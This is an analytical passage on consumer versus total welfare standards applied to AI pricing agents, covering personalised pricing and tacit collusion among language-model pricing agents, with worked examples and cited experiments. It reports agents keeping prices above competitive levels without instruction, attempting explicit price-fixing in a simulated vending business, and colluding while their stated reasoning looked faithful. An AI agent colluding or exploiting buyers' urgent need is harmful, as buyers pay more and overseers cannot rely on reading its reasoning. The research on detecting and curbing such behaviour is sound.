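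That last reply rests on a guess about how legislatures behave, as Kaplow more or less admits. Recent US figures don't settle whether the guess is right, because they don't show how Congress would have set taxes if competition law had been different. Bloomberg Government reports that the richest Americans' share of wealth is at its highest since the Second World War, but the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found a slight fall in income inequality.

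Williamson also worried, in a passage Pittman quotes, that transfers to firms may cause social discontent, which can do harm that the calculation of surplus leaves out. A later tax cut might not undo the discontent, particularly if customers never connect the tax cut with the transfer.

The claim that a legal rule discourages work as much as a tax does also assumes that people respond to both in the same way. An employee may turn down overtime because of the tax on it, yet never think about how competition law affects what the extra pay will buy. If so, redistributing through prices would discourage work less than redistributing through taxes. The claim also assumes that what people buy doesn't affect how much they work. Cheap childcare lets some parents work longer hours, so keeping its price down could offset some of the disincentive to work. Income is also an imperfect guide to need, since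 someone who has to buy a wheelchair is worse off than someone with the same income who doesn't.

Kaplow acknowledges that the theory has exceptions, many of which justify taxing some goods more heavily than others. But he doubts that they support the consumer welfare standard, which favours consumption of all goods. Even where an exception applies, a tax or subsidy on the particular good would usually work better than a competition rule. This seems right as far as it goes. The exceptions support making particular goods cheap, such as childcare and wheelchairs, but have little bearing on how much a mug retailer's profit should count.

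### Does surplus measure wellbeing?

Glick (2018), in *The Unsound Theory Behind the Consumer (and Total) Welfare Goal in Antitrust*, argues against an assumption behind the debate about weights, which is that surplus is worth adding up. What people would pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as on how much good it would do them.

Glick and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. A poor family needs a pituitary extract so that their child can grow normally, and a rich hobbyist wants the same extract to grow a giant gerbil. The hobbyist would pay more, so surplus is higher if the hobbyist gets it. Switching to the consumer welfare standard doesn't change this result, because both are consumers, and neither does giving profit a lower weight.

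The economist Peter Hammond, whom Glick and colleagues quote, argues that treating every dollar as equally valuable is already a judgement about whose wellbeing matters more. On his view, economists can't avoid that judgement by adding up money.

The result can even depend on the unit of measurement. Glick and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Kjell Arne Brekke, in which a policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test with gains measured in apples but fails it with gains measured in bananas. The same could happen in a queue for refunds. Suppose an agent serves a rich customer first, which saves her an hour that she values at 60. A poorer customer then waits three extra hours, which he values at 10 each. Together, the customers gain 30 if the agent measures in money but lose two hours if it measures in time, and nothing about the queue determines which unit it should use.

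Glick concludes that competition law should drop both standards, but the argument doesn't quite support that in the simplest cases. If the agent raises the price of a mug from 2 to 6, no buyer is better off and most are worse off, whether we measure in money, hours or some other good. The difficulty arises when some buyers gain and others lose, or when we compare buyers' losses with the firm's profit. The total welfare standard has to compare losses with profit whenever it permits harm to consumers, so the criticism damages it more than the consumer welfare standard.

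Weights for individual people would deal with Posner's example better than a single weight for profit. If a unit of money counted ten times as much for the poor family as for the hobbyist, the family would get the extract if they could offer more than a tenth of the hobbyist's price. Glick and colleagues would go further and judge policies by a "dashboard" of factors that influence wellbeing. A legislature could perhaps use one, but an agent probably couldn't consult it before repricing thousands of household goods.

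### From lawmakers to a firm's agent

Pittman and Kaplow were writing about governments, so applying their arguments to an agent that works for one firm takes further reasoning. A competition law covers so many firms that exceptions such as the fountain pens may not matter much. A single agent might work for a merchant who earns less than most of the shop's customers, and a rule based on averages would then favour the richer side every time. A developer that trained one model for thousands of firms would be more like a lawmaker.

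Kaplow's argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that gives up 12 in profit to spare customers a loss of 10 wastes 2, just as a court would, and taxes respond to people's incomes whether a court or an agent affected them. But in Kaplow's example, the government chooses both the rule and the tax, and an agent can't set taxes. If it ignores distribution, it is relying on a legislature to redistribute, which the legislature may not do.

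The argument also gives no reason to allow pure transfers. Kaplow objects to sacrificing total surplus for distribution, but paying the customer the refund of 20 sacrifices none. An agent that gave profit a weight of 0.99 would pay the refund and still switch to the slower carrier. Such a small preference for customers avoids nearly all the waste Kaplow warns about, so it is probably the easiest part of the distributional argument to defend for an agent. The preference still depends on customers usually being poorer than owners.

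Farrell and Katz say that competition authorities would often lack the data to compare the incomes of consumers, workers and owners. An AI agent might be able to make the comparison itself. A retailer's agent may know a customer's address, past purchases and choice of payment plan, and could use them to guess which customers would suffer most from a higher price. It probably knows much less about who owns the retailer's shares. The retailer could also use these guesses to charge people more, which is a good reason to be wary of letting the agent make them.

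Even an agent that used the information only to help poorer customers would run into Kaplow's original problem. Suppose its discounts save a customer 300 a year, but only while her income is below 30,000. If she earns slightly more, she loses the 300, just as if a tax or benefit rule had taken it. One retailer's discount is unlikely to change how much anybody works, but if hundreds of firms' agents gave similar discounts, a small pay rise could cost her thousands without any legislature having decided that it should.

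## Personalised pricing as a test case

Personalised pricing means basing each buyer's price on an estimate of what that buyer would pay. A retailer does this when it uses its agent's guesses about customers to charge some of them more. The two welfare standards give very different results here, because personalised pricing in its purest form maximises total surplus and leaves consumers with none of it.

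The mug retailer has no rivals and pays 2 per mug, and its most profitable single price is 6. Suppose its agent learns exactly what each buyer would pay and charges that amount. A buyer who values a mug at 9 pays 9, and one who values it at 3 pays 3. Sales double from 4 units to 8, because the agent can win another customer without cutting everyone else's price.

| Pricing | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
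|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 2 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| One price of 6 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Each buyer pays full value | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Top price of 6, with personal discounts | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Compared with a single price of 6, charging each consumer full value raises total surplus by 8 and lowers consumer surplus by 8. It therefore passes the total welfare standard but fails the consumer welfare standard. It also passes a weighted test if profit counts for more than half as much as consumer surplus. Compared with a price of 2, it leaves total surplus unchanged but transfers all 32 from consumers to the retailer.

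The last row shows a version that passes both standards when the baseline is 6. The agent keeps 6 as its top price and charges less only to people who would otherwise go without. Nobody pays more than before, and the extra sales bring in 8. But discounts also make a high top price less costly for the retailer, because the agent can win back the buyers it drives away. With a top price of 9, consumer surplus would be only 0.5. A discounts-only rule therefore doesn't protect consumers unless something stops the top price from rising.

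### How data can help or hurt buyers

No real seller knows exactly what everyone would pay, so an agent can at best sort buyers into groups and charge each group the price that earns most from it. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) showed that, depending on how buyers are sorted, a monopolist and its customers can end up with any division of surplus that meets three conditions. Consumer surplus can't be negative, the seller must earn at least as much as it would from its best single price, and total surplus can't exceed what all worthwhile sales would create.

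In the mug example, consumers could therefore end up with anything from 0 to 16, compared with 8 at the single price. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, gives counterexamples to one of the original paper's propositions about a particular kind of sorting, but finds that this kind of sorting can still achieve almost all of these divisions.

A market with two types of buyer shows how data can help consumers. Suppose six people would pay 8 for a mug, six would pay 4, and each mug costs the retailer 2. With one price, the retailer charges 8 and makes a profit of 36, since a price of 4 would bring in only 24. Consumers get no surplus, because half of them pay full value and the other half buy nothing. If the agent can identify every buyer, it also sells to the second half at 4. Profit rises to 48, and consumers still get no surplus.

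Suppose the data are less precise and identify only three of the people who would pay 8, leaving the other three in a group with the six who would pay 4. In this group, a price of 8 earns a profit of 18 from three sales, and a price of 4 earns the same profit from nine. If the agent charges the group 4, three people get a mug for 4 less than they would have paid. Consumer surplus is then 12 and total profit is 36, so the whole gain from using the data goes to consumers.

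Better data can also hurt consumers. If nine people would pay at most 4 and three would pay up to 8, the best single price is 4, which gives consumers 12 and the retailer 24. An agent that identifies the three charges them 8, and the retailer gains the 12 that consumers lose. The same twelve people buy mugs either way, so this is a pure transfer.

These examples show what is possible, but firms may act very differently. In the first market, the retailer earns 48 by identifying everyone and only 36 with the grouping that is best for consumers, so it has an incentive to seek the more precise data. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) cites economist Hal Varian's result that price discrimination can raise total surplus only if it raises total output, which provides a simple check. If an agent starts personalising prices and sells no more than before, it has not increased total surplus.

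### Evidence from job advertisements and taxis

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) tested personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The buyers were mostly small firms, so consumer surplus here means those firms' surplus. In August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly offered each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99. Dubé and Misra then estimated each firm's sensitivity to price from its registration answers, such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered employees.

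They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personalised prices ran from $126 to $6,292, and 63% of firms would have paid less than $327. Consumer surplus would still have fallen by 25%, because the minority who paid more would have lost so much. ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill. This cap made a large difference. The changes below are in dollars per prospective customer. Revenue is close to profit here because an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing.

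| Personalised prices compared with one price | Consumer surplus | Revenue | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, against $327 | −23.82 | +7.56 | −16.26 |
| $499 cap, against $327 | −1.94 | +3.20 | +1.26 |
| $499 cap, against $249 | −12.07 | about +4 | about −8 |

Personalised pricing fails both standards without the cap. The standards disagree when the cap is applied, though the rise of 1.26 is small enough that errors in the estimates could reverse it. The result also depends on the baseline. The capped prices fail both standards when compared with $249, the price ZipRecruiter adopted, and every firm in the first experiment would have paid more than the original $99.

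A second experiment that autumn tested the predictions on 5,315 new firms. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices of up to $499. These were close to the predicted figures. Nobody can observe consumer surplus directly, so all the figures for it come from the demand estimates and are harder to check.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises work by the economist Nicholas Buchholz and four co-authors on 1.9 million taxi ride requests in Prague from 2016 to 2018. They estimated how each rider weighed money against waiting time, then simulated other ways of setting fares. In the simulations, personalised fares raised total surplus by about 5% but lowered consumer surplus by 2–3%, compared with a uniform pricing rule that ignored riders' individual preferences. About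 62.5% of riders were better off.

The baseline also matters here, because riders on this platform actually chose among competing bids from drivers. In the simulation, replacing those bids with a uniform price set by the platform cut consumer surplus by about a third. This change did far more harm than personalising the platform's price.

### When agents bargain with agents

Sellers have usually had to infer willingness to pay from records such as past purchases, but a buyer who sends an AI agent to shop may give them better evidence. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 conversations between an agent shopping for headphones and an agent playing the seller. In half, the buyer's agent had a description of its principal, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. In the other half, it had a budget between $50 and $500 and an instruction to keep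 the figure secret. A third agent read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

When the buyer's agent worked from a description of the buyer, an extra $100 of willingness to pay raised the estimate by about $100, compared with only $21 when the agent had a secret budget. Removing every remark about who the buyer was lowered the first figure only to $93, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed enough. Alavi and Nozari had assigned a willingness to pay to each description themselves, and all the agents ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment measured how good the estimates were, but the seller never used them to set a price, so the results include no figure for consumer or total surplus.

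An agent can also discover what a buyer would pay by starting high and coming down slowly, since eager buyers tend to accept early and others hold out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each playing both buyer and seller. The most successful model opened far above cost, then made careful concessions. It won the largest share of the surplus and completed the most deals. The model that conceded fastest did worst as a buyer on both counts. More deals mean more total surplus when the buyer values the item above the seller's cost, so a hard-bargaining seller may do well by the total welfare standard even as it leaves buyers with less.

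Not every agent bargains this way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that two types of buyer paid almost the same wholesale prices in simulated supply chains, with a median of 40 for both. This result concerns prices rather than surplus, but it gives reason not to assume that every language model will personalise prices well without training or instructions to do so.

Buyers' agents could also push prices down by comparing more offers and catching hidden charges. How much of the savings buyers keep depends on how sellers respond. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which half the customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra for them. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day while sellers' prices stayed fixed, but only $8.70 after sellers adapted by raising the daily rate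 and cutting fees. Of that $8.70, $3.70 came from making sure users got a car at all. People without assistants paid about $0.40 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Huang and Xiao measured spending and sellers' revenue, not consumer or total surplus.

A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily leave its user better off. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two sellers offering complicated subscription contracts to an AI buyer. One version of the buyer turned the terms into arithmetic for a calculator, and another received verified total prices. On a fixed set of offers, the calculator version chose the best option 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version given total prices.

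Ning then worked out which prices and wording would be profitable for the sellers against each version, and took the outcome that was worst for consumers. Consumer surplus was 33 with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. Total surplus rose less, from 82 to 88, so most of the consumers' extra 20 came out of the sellers' profit. The ranking is uncertain because resampling the scenarios sometimes reversed it. The sellers set their prices before knowing anything about the individual buyer, so this was not personalised pricing.

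Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, reach a related conclusion in a theoretical model that tracks consumer surplus and platform profit. A shopping assistant that ranks products correctly can still leave some buyers worse off, even when their best option gets cheaper. Those buyers see a lower-quality product recommended beside it, give too much weight to the price difference, and switch.

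Agents on both sides can also block sales that would benefit both principals. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that this can happen even when the two agents follow the same fairness rule. Suppose the rule requires that the price leave the buyer at least a quarter of a mug's value. The seller's agent thinks this buyer values the mug at 8 and asks for 6. The buyer's agent puts the value at 7 and will pay at most 5.25. No sale takes place, although the mug costs the retailer only 2. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about how much the buyer values the mug.

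Buyers' agents cannot protect buyers if sellers shut them out. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) describes how firms have used lawsuits and technical barriers against shopping tools, and gives Amazon's blocking of agents from Perplexity and ChatGPT as a recent example.

### Objections that surplus leaves out

If the agent charges one person 9 and another 3 for the same mug, many people would call that unfair without calculating any surplus. Both standards add up gains and losses, so a price difference alone violates neither. Dubé and Misra mention a criterion from the study of fair division, "no envy", under which nobody would rather have someone else's deal. In their setting, only charging everyone the same price satisfies it.

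The usual reply is that a single price treats people equally but shuts some of them out. At a price of 6, nobody who values a mug at 5 gets one. The technology trade association CCIA argues that personalised prices work mostly as discounts for price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer. CCIA's members have an interest in the practice, but some evidence supports the claim. At ZipRecruiter, small firms and those hiring part-time staff were the most likely to pay less. In Prague, the riders most sensitive to price and waiting saw their surplus nearly triple, while the least sensitive lost about half of theirs. Dubé and Misra also tried two measures of consumer welfare that give more weight to buyers with little surplus. Even without the cap, personalised pricing raised one by 39% and the other by 1%.

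But willingness to pay is a poor guide to wealth. Someone without a car may accept a high price because they can't reach another shop. Dubé and Misra cite a study by the economist John List in which dealers in sports cards used buyers' minority status as a sign of what they would pay. The reply therefore works only where poorer buyers pay less, and an agent that only maximises profit has no reason to check whether they do.

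Firms have their own reason for restraint, since customers who feel overcharged may leave. Xie cites an experiment on people who had recently paid more for an item that the seller then discounted. Showing them deeper discounts cut their later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. That restraint depends on customers finding out, but ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, and Dubé and Misra thought most customers would never learn that others paid a different amount.

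Urgent need raises a harder problem. Suppose the retailer sells heaters for 40, and a customer whose heating has failed in January would pay 90. If the agent notices and charges 90, it transfers 50 from the customer to the retailer, and total surplus doesn't change. The consumer welfare standard counts the loss of 50, but it would count the same loss if the customer were buying a lamp on a whim. Neither standard takes into account that the agent exploited an emergency.

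Economists often argue that high prices in emergencies save scarce goods for those who need them most and encourage firms to supply more. That can justify a higher price for everybody when heaters are running out, but not charging one desperate customer 90 while the warehouse is full and everyone else pays 40, because charging her an extra 50 doesn't save a heater for anyone.

Measuring surplus also doesn't account for how the agent obtained its information. A customer who gets a discount because the agent examined her medical purchases counts as a winner under both standards, even if she would be horrified to learn why. People can agree to share their data, but they may do so for a purpose other than pricing. ZipRecruiter based its prices only on facts that firms had knowingly reported, but the firms had reported them so that the site could find suitable applicants. Similarly, a seller can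 set a price using the description that a buyer gave a shopping agent to get help.

Another reply is that restricting data can backfire. Dubé and Misra compared 62 combinations of the ZipRecruiter data. Personalising prices with any of them left customers with less total surplus than the single price of $327, but using all the data harmed customers less than using some of the smaller sets. Protecting privacy need not make buyers worse off, though. In the Prague simulations, charging more for a faster pickup, without using personal data, left consumer surplus slightly higher than uniform pricing did. It raised the platform's profit by less than 1%, compared with about 8% for fully personalised fares, so the platform would bear most of the cost of protecting riders' privacy.

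Finally, buyers may spend time and effort hiding what they would pay. They might delete their browsing history, feign reluctance, or leave a full basket for a week in the hope of a discount. A complete measure of either surplus would subtract this effort, but a calculation based on prices and sales omits it. In the mug market, charging everyone full value raises total surplus by 8 across 8 mugs, so the whole gain would disappear if each buyer spent effort worth 1 per mug on hiding what they would pay.

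Hiding isn't always worthwhile. A firm that misdescribed itself to ZipRecruiter would have received worse matches, and because the prices depended on 133 variables, it would have struggled to know which lie to tell. AI agents could make hiding easier, but Alavi and Nozari's results suggest that telling an agent to be discreet won't be enough when it knows a lot about its principal. They propose stronger defences, such as shopping through an anonymous intermediary or rotating between profiles, but each makes the agent worse at finding what its principal wants.

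## Collusion between pricing agents

Prices can rise when several sellers stop undercutting one another. Unlike personalised pricing, which a single seller can do with good information about its buyers, this requires no information about buyers. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Firms did this long before they had AI agents, but agents might do it without anyone at the firms intending or noticing it.

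### Why an agent might stop undercutting

Suppose two retailers sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them 2. Every day 100 buyers, who each value a charger at 10, buy one from whichever retailer is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices are whole numbers. If both retailers charge 3, each sells 50 chargers and earns a profit of 50. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price, because it would make no profit at 2 and lose every customer if it charged more than 3.

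If both charge 6, each earns 200. Either could then cut its price to 5, win all 100 buyers and earn 300. If the retailers competed only once, the cut would be profitable. But they compete every day and can see each other's prices, so the rival can respond tomorrow by going back to 3. The retailer that cut its price would then gain 100 today and lose 150 on every later day. An agent told only to maximise long-run profit could work this out and stay at 6 without exchanging a message with the other agent.

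Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition under which the high price holds, if any cut that the rival detects ends it for good. Let H be a seller's profit at the high price, D its profit on the day it undercuts, and L its profit once both have gone back to the low price. If δ is what a unit of tomorrow's profit is worth today and ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut, the seller keeps to the high price when

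δ ≥ (D − H) / [(D − H) + ρ(H − L)]

In the charger market, undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least 100 / (100 + 150ρ), where ρ is the probability that the rival notices. This minimum is 0.4 if the rival is certain to notice, and about 0.57 if erratic sales give it only an even chance of noticing. If the rival could never notice, undercutting would always pay.

### What language models do

Work on collusion between language models starts with an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The products differed slightly, so a seller that charged a bit more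 than its rival kept some of its customers. Each unit cost the seller 1, and the competitive price, at which neither seller could increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.93.

Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt's extra information doesn't explain the gap.

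Fish and colleagues then looked for signs of retaliation. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several rounds. The researchers also reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which made the agent set a higher price. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but they may be only a small part of the explanation, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

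Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first prompt, but only 29% of runs with the second prompt ended above the competitive price.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a similar market and ran them on the cheapest models from four developers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. The GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price, not because they competed, so buyers were still hurt.

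Differences between agents can weaken collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested pricing agents using a version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run on their own computers. Two agents told to value future profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap shrank to 10% when one of the two was told to value only the current round's profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

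Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion broke down as they added sellers, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they measured all of these against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same method gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

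| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

With five sellers, prices never settled, but buyers were still paying well above the competitive price.

The information an agent sees may matter more than any of this. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) mostly used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and varied how it connected to the market. In one set-up, the agent chose a price every round after reading a full record of past prices, including its rival's. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Pairs of agents with the full record kept prices high, while pairs with the summary drove prices down almost to the competitive level, even when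 their prompt contained the wording that had produced near-monopoly profits for GPT-4.

Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. Asking for a mix of prices instead of a single price did not lower prices. Hiding the rival's price, or summarising the record, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. This fits the role of ρ in the formula, but hiding the rival's price does not reliably prevent high prices. In one run, one agent had the full record and the other couldn't see its rival's prices. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were safe, and buyers received only 39% of the surplus.

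Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. Retaliation may not always be the cause of high prices. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that algorithms that learn by trial and error can get stuck at high prices because they try too few alternatives. Buyers lose the same amount whatever the cause, but the remedy would differ.

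### Whether instructions prevent it

If wording can raise prices, it might also lower them. Keppo and colleagues told agents running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how. The instruction cut the price charged by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1. This did much more than stop collusion, because it pushed the price below the competitive level and left each seller with about a tenth of what it would earn there. Few firms would choose to give such an instruction. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have no incentive to do so and that an authority might be unable to check.

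Garra compared three remedies, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The mildest was a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second subtracted expected damages from the profits the agents saw, in proportion to how far and how long they had overcharged, without explaining the deduction. The last added a third seller that set its price at random near the old competitive level. In the index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The last row uses benchmarks recalculated for three sellers.

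| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed more than half of the excess. Under the other prompt, prices were slightly below the competitive level without the warning and a little higher with it. Seven runs are too few to conclude much from that difference.

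In a third test, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026, *Institutional AI*) had pairs of agents choose how much of several products to sell, with the total supply determining prices. A written constitution that prohibited collusion made no reliable difference across 90 runs. When a separate system watched the market and imposed sanctions, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

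These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave agents different instructions and used different markets. Garra's text warned of penalties but did not forbid anything, so an agent could treat the penalties as another cost to weigh against profit. The other two experiments prohibited collusion, but agents set prices in one and quantities in the other. An agent that sets prices can comply by charging less. In the quantity market, firms collude by each withdrawing from some products, which can look like sensible specialisation, so an agent might not recognise that the constitution forbids it.

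The model matters too. GPT-5-mini set extreme prices even without the instruction. Two of its agents told to care only about the current round also priced near cost. When one agent couldn't see the other's prices, the instruction lowered the price only to 1.44, close to the competitive level. Nobody has yet tested the same wording across all these models, markets and set-ups, so a firm can't assume that a prompt that worked in one setting will work in its own.

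### Harm that total surplus leaves out

In the charger market, a price rise from 3 to 6 transfers 300 from the 100 buyers to the sellers. Consumer surplus falls from 700 to 400, and profit rises from 100 to 400. Total surplus stays at 800 because everyone still buys a charger. The rise violates the consumer welfare standard but not the total welfare standard, which would also permit a further rise to 10.

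Bichler and colleagues used one market in which buyers purchase a fixed quantity and one in which buyers drop out as prices rise. In the first, sellers have a unit cost of 0.10 and supply 1,000 units a round to buyers who value each unit at 0.36, so total surplus is always 260 a round. The second is the market that Fish and colleagues used, in slightly different units.

| Market and agents | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
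|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand, summary only | 247 | 13 | 260 |
| Fixed demand, full record | 38 | 222 | 260 |
| Falling demand, competitive price | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
| Falling demand, summary only | 66.1 | 49.0 | 115.1 |
| Falling demand, full record | 33.7 | 67.4 | 101.1 |

Under fixed demand, agents with the full record left buyers 15% of the surplus, compared with 95% for agents with the summary. This difference affects consumer surplus but not total surplus. In the other market, the high prices are harmful by both standards, but the harm to buyers is larger than the fall in total surplus. Compared with the competitive price, buyers lose 37.8, while total surplus falls by 15.0, or 12.9%.

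An agent limited only by total welfare could therefore take part in some collusion. Demand is rarely perfectly fixed, but demand for a necessity can be nearly fixed for a while, and a limit that tolerates small predicted losses would permit more collusion. For example, two mug retailers that raised their prices together from 2 to 3 would lower total surplus by only 0.5.

Collusion can even lower production costs. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which two firms divided the market, each dropping the product that the other could make more cheaply. Total surplus could therefore rise, even though buyers no longer had a choice of seller. As in Williamson's analysis of mergers, the result depends on whether the cost savings outweigh the loss from reduced sales.

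Giving profit slightly less weight than consumer surplus would rule out the rise from 3 to 6, as it ruled out withholding the refund, but it would still allow collusion that cut costs by enough.

### The appeal to longer-run effects

Supporters of total welfare can reply that this calculation leaves out later effects. High profits attract new sellers, who spend money on warehouses and websites to serve people who already had somewhere to buy. If a third retailer spends 100 a day to sell chargers and also charges 6, total surplus falls by 100. Firms that don't have to compete for customers may also make less effort to cut costs. John Hicks, one of the economists behind the Kaldor-Hicks test, suggested in 1935 that the best thing about a monopoly was the quiet life. The lack of pressure could also make firms slower to improve their products.

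Because the immediate change in total surplus is zero, any longer-run loss would be enough to condemn the collusion and any longer-run gain enough to excuse it. Each of these effects can go either way. The high price may attract a new seller that undercuts the others instead of joining them, which helps restore competition. Higher profits can also pay for research that a firm on thin margins couldn't afford. None of these experiments can show whether the longer-run effect is a gain or a loss, since their products never improve and Garra's entrant arrived because the experiment added it, not because profits were high.

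The reply is strongest as an argument for a general ban. A legislature that expects collusion to lower total surplus on average can prohibit all of it, which is roughly how Pittman defended the outright ban on price-fixing. But an agent that checks each price against its predicted effect on total surplus would predict no immediate loss for the charger. It would then have to guess how the price might affect entry and research years later, and training for profit could bias that guess, just as it could bias estimates of savings. Supporters of total welfare would do better to give the agent a separate rule against collusion.

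Even when the reply works, the case against the collusion oddly rests on the 100 that the new retailer wasted and gives no weight to the 300 that buyers lost.

### When an agent matches a rival's price

Agents have also tried explicit price-fixing in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Such conduct is easier to judge than an agent matching a rival's public price. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, although some lawmakers have begun writing rules specifically for pricing algorithms. Matching is also often good for buyers, as when a shop competes by matching a rival's discount.

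Matching a price rise is harder to defend. Suppose both retailers charge 3 for the charger and the rival raises its price to 6. If the agent stays at 3 and its retailer has enough stock for every buyer, buyers lose nothing. If the agent matches the rival at 6, they lose 300 in total. On this calculation the agent caused the loss, even though the rival raised its price first. The match therefore fails the consumer welfare standard when the baseline is the agent's own previous price, but it passes the total welfare standard.

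Bichler and colleagues give an example of how price matching alone can raise prices. They paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after every round in which it made a sale and lowered it one step after every round in which it didn't. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the program. Equal prices split the buyers, so the program always made a sale and kept raising its price. By round 21 both were charging the most that buyers would pay. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

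An agent's profit is a poor guide to its responsibility for high prices. In Lee's markets with a mix of models, Gemini opened with the highest prices and helped keep them high, but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A penalty based on profit would therefore fall mainly on the followers, while penalizing the first seller to raise prices would punish Gemini, which gained less from the increase.

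The agent's written reasoning may not settle the question either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best reflected how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. They conclude that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion.

A better test is whether the price would still make sense if the rival could not respond to it. When a charger costs 2 and the rival sells it for 6, an agent that considered only today's profit would sell at 5 and earn 300 rather than match the rival's price and earn 200. Matching is worthwhile only because it keeps the rival from cutting its price later. If a shortage had raised both retailers' costs to 5, matching at 6 would earn the most even on a single day, so the agent would have done nothing wrong.

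This test is more lenient than the consumer welfare standard, which would also forbid the move from 3 to 5. But if one firm charges 5, its rival has a reason to charge 4, and both prices soon return to 3, whereas a price of 6 can last if both firms charge it. A firm that adopted the test would see its daily profit fall from 200 to 50 once prices came down. Its agent could still match any rival's price cut that left it a profit, and raise its price when its costs rose.

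## Suppliers, workers and rivals as third parties

Collusion between pricing agents hurts buyers, the group the consumer welfare standard protects. But a retailer's agent also bargains with suppliers, affects the staff's hours and pay, and takes sales from rivals. When it gains at the expense of these groups, buyers may lose nothing or even pay less.

### Whose losses count

Under the consumer welfare standard, a supplier's or worker's loss matters only if consumers are also harmed. If a shop's agent gets 10 off a supplier's bill and the shop's prices stay the same, the standard permits it.

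Total surplus covers more people. Suppliers are sellers, so their profit is part of producer surplus. Workers sell their labour, so whatever they earn above the lowest pay they would have accepted is part of it too. The sum of ΔC and ΔF used so far included only buyers and the firm. The fuller version is

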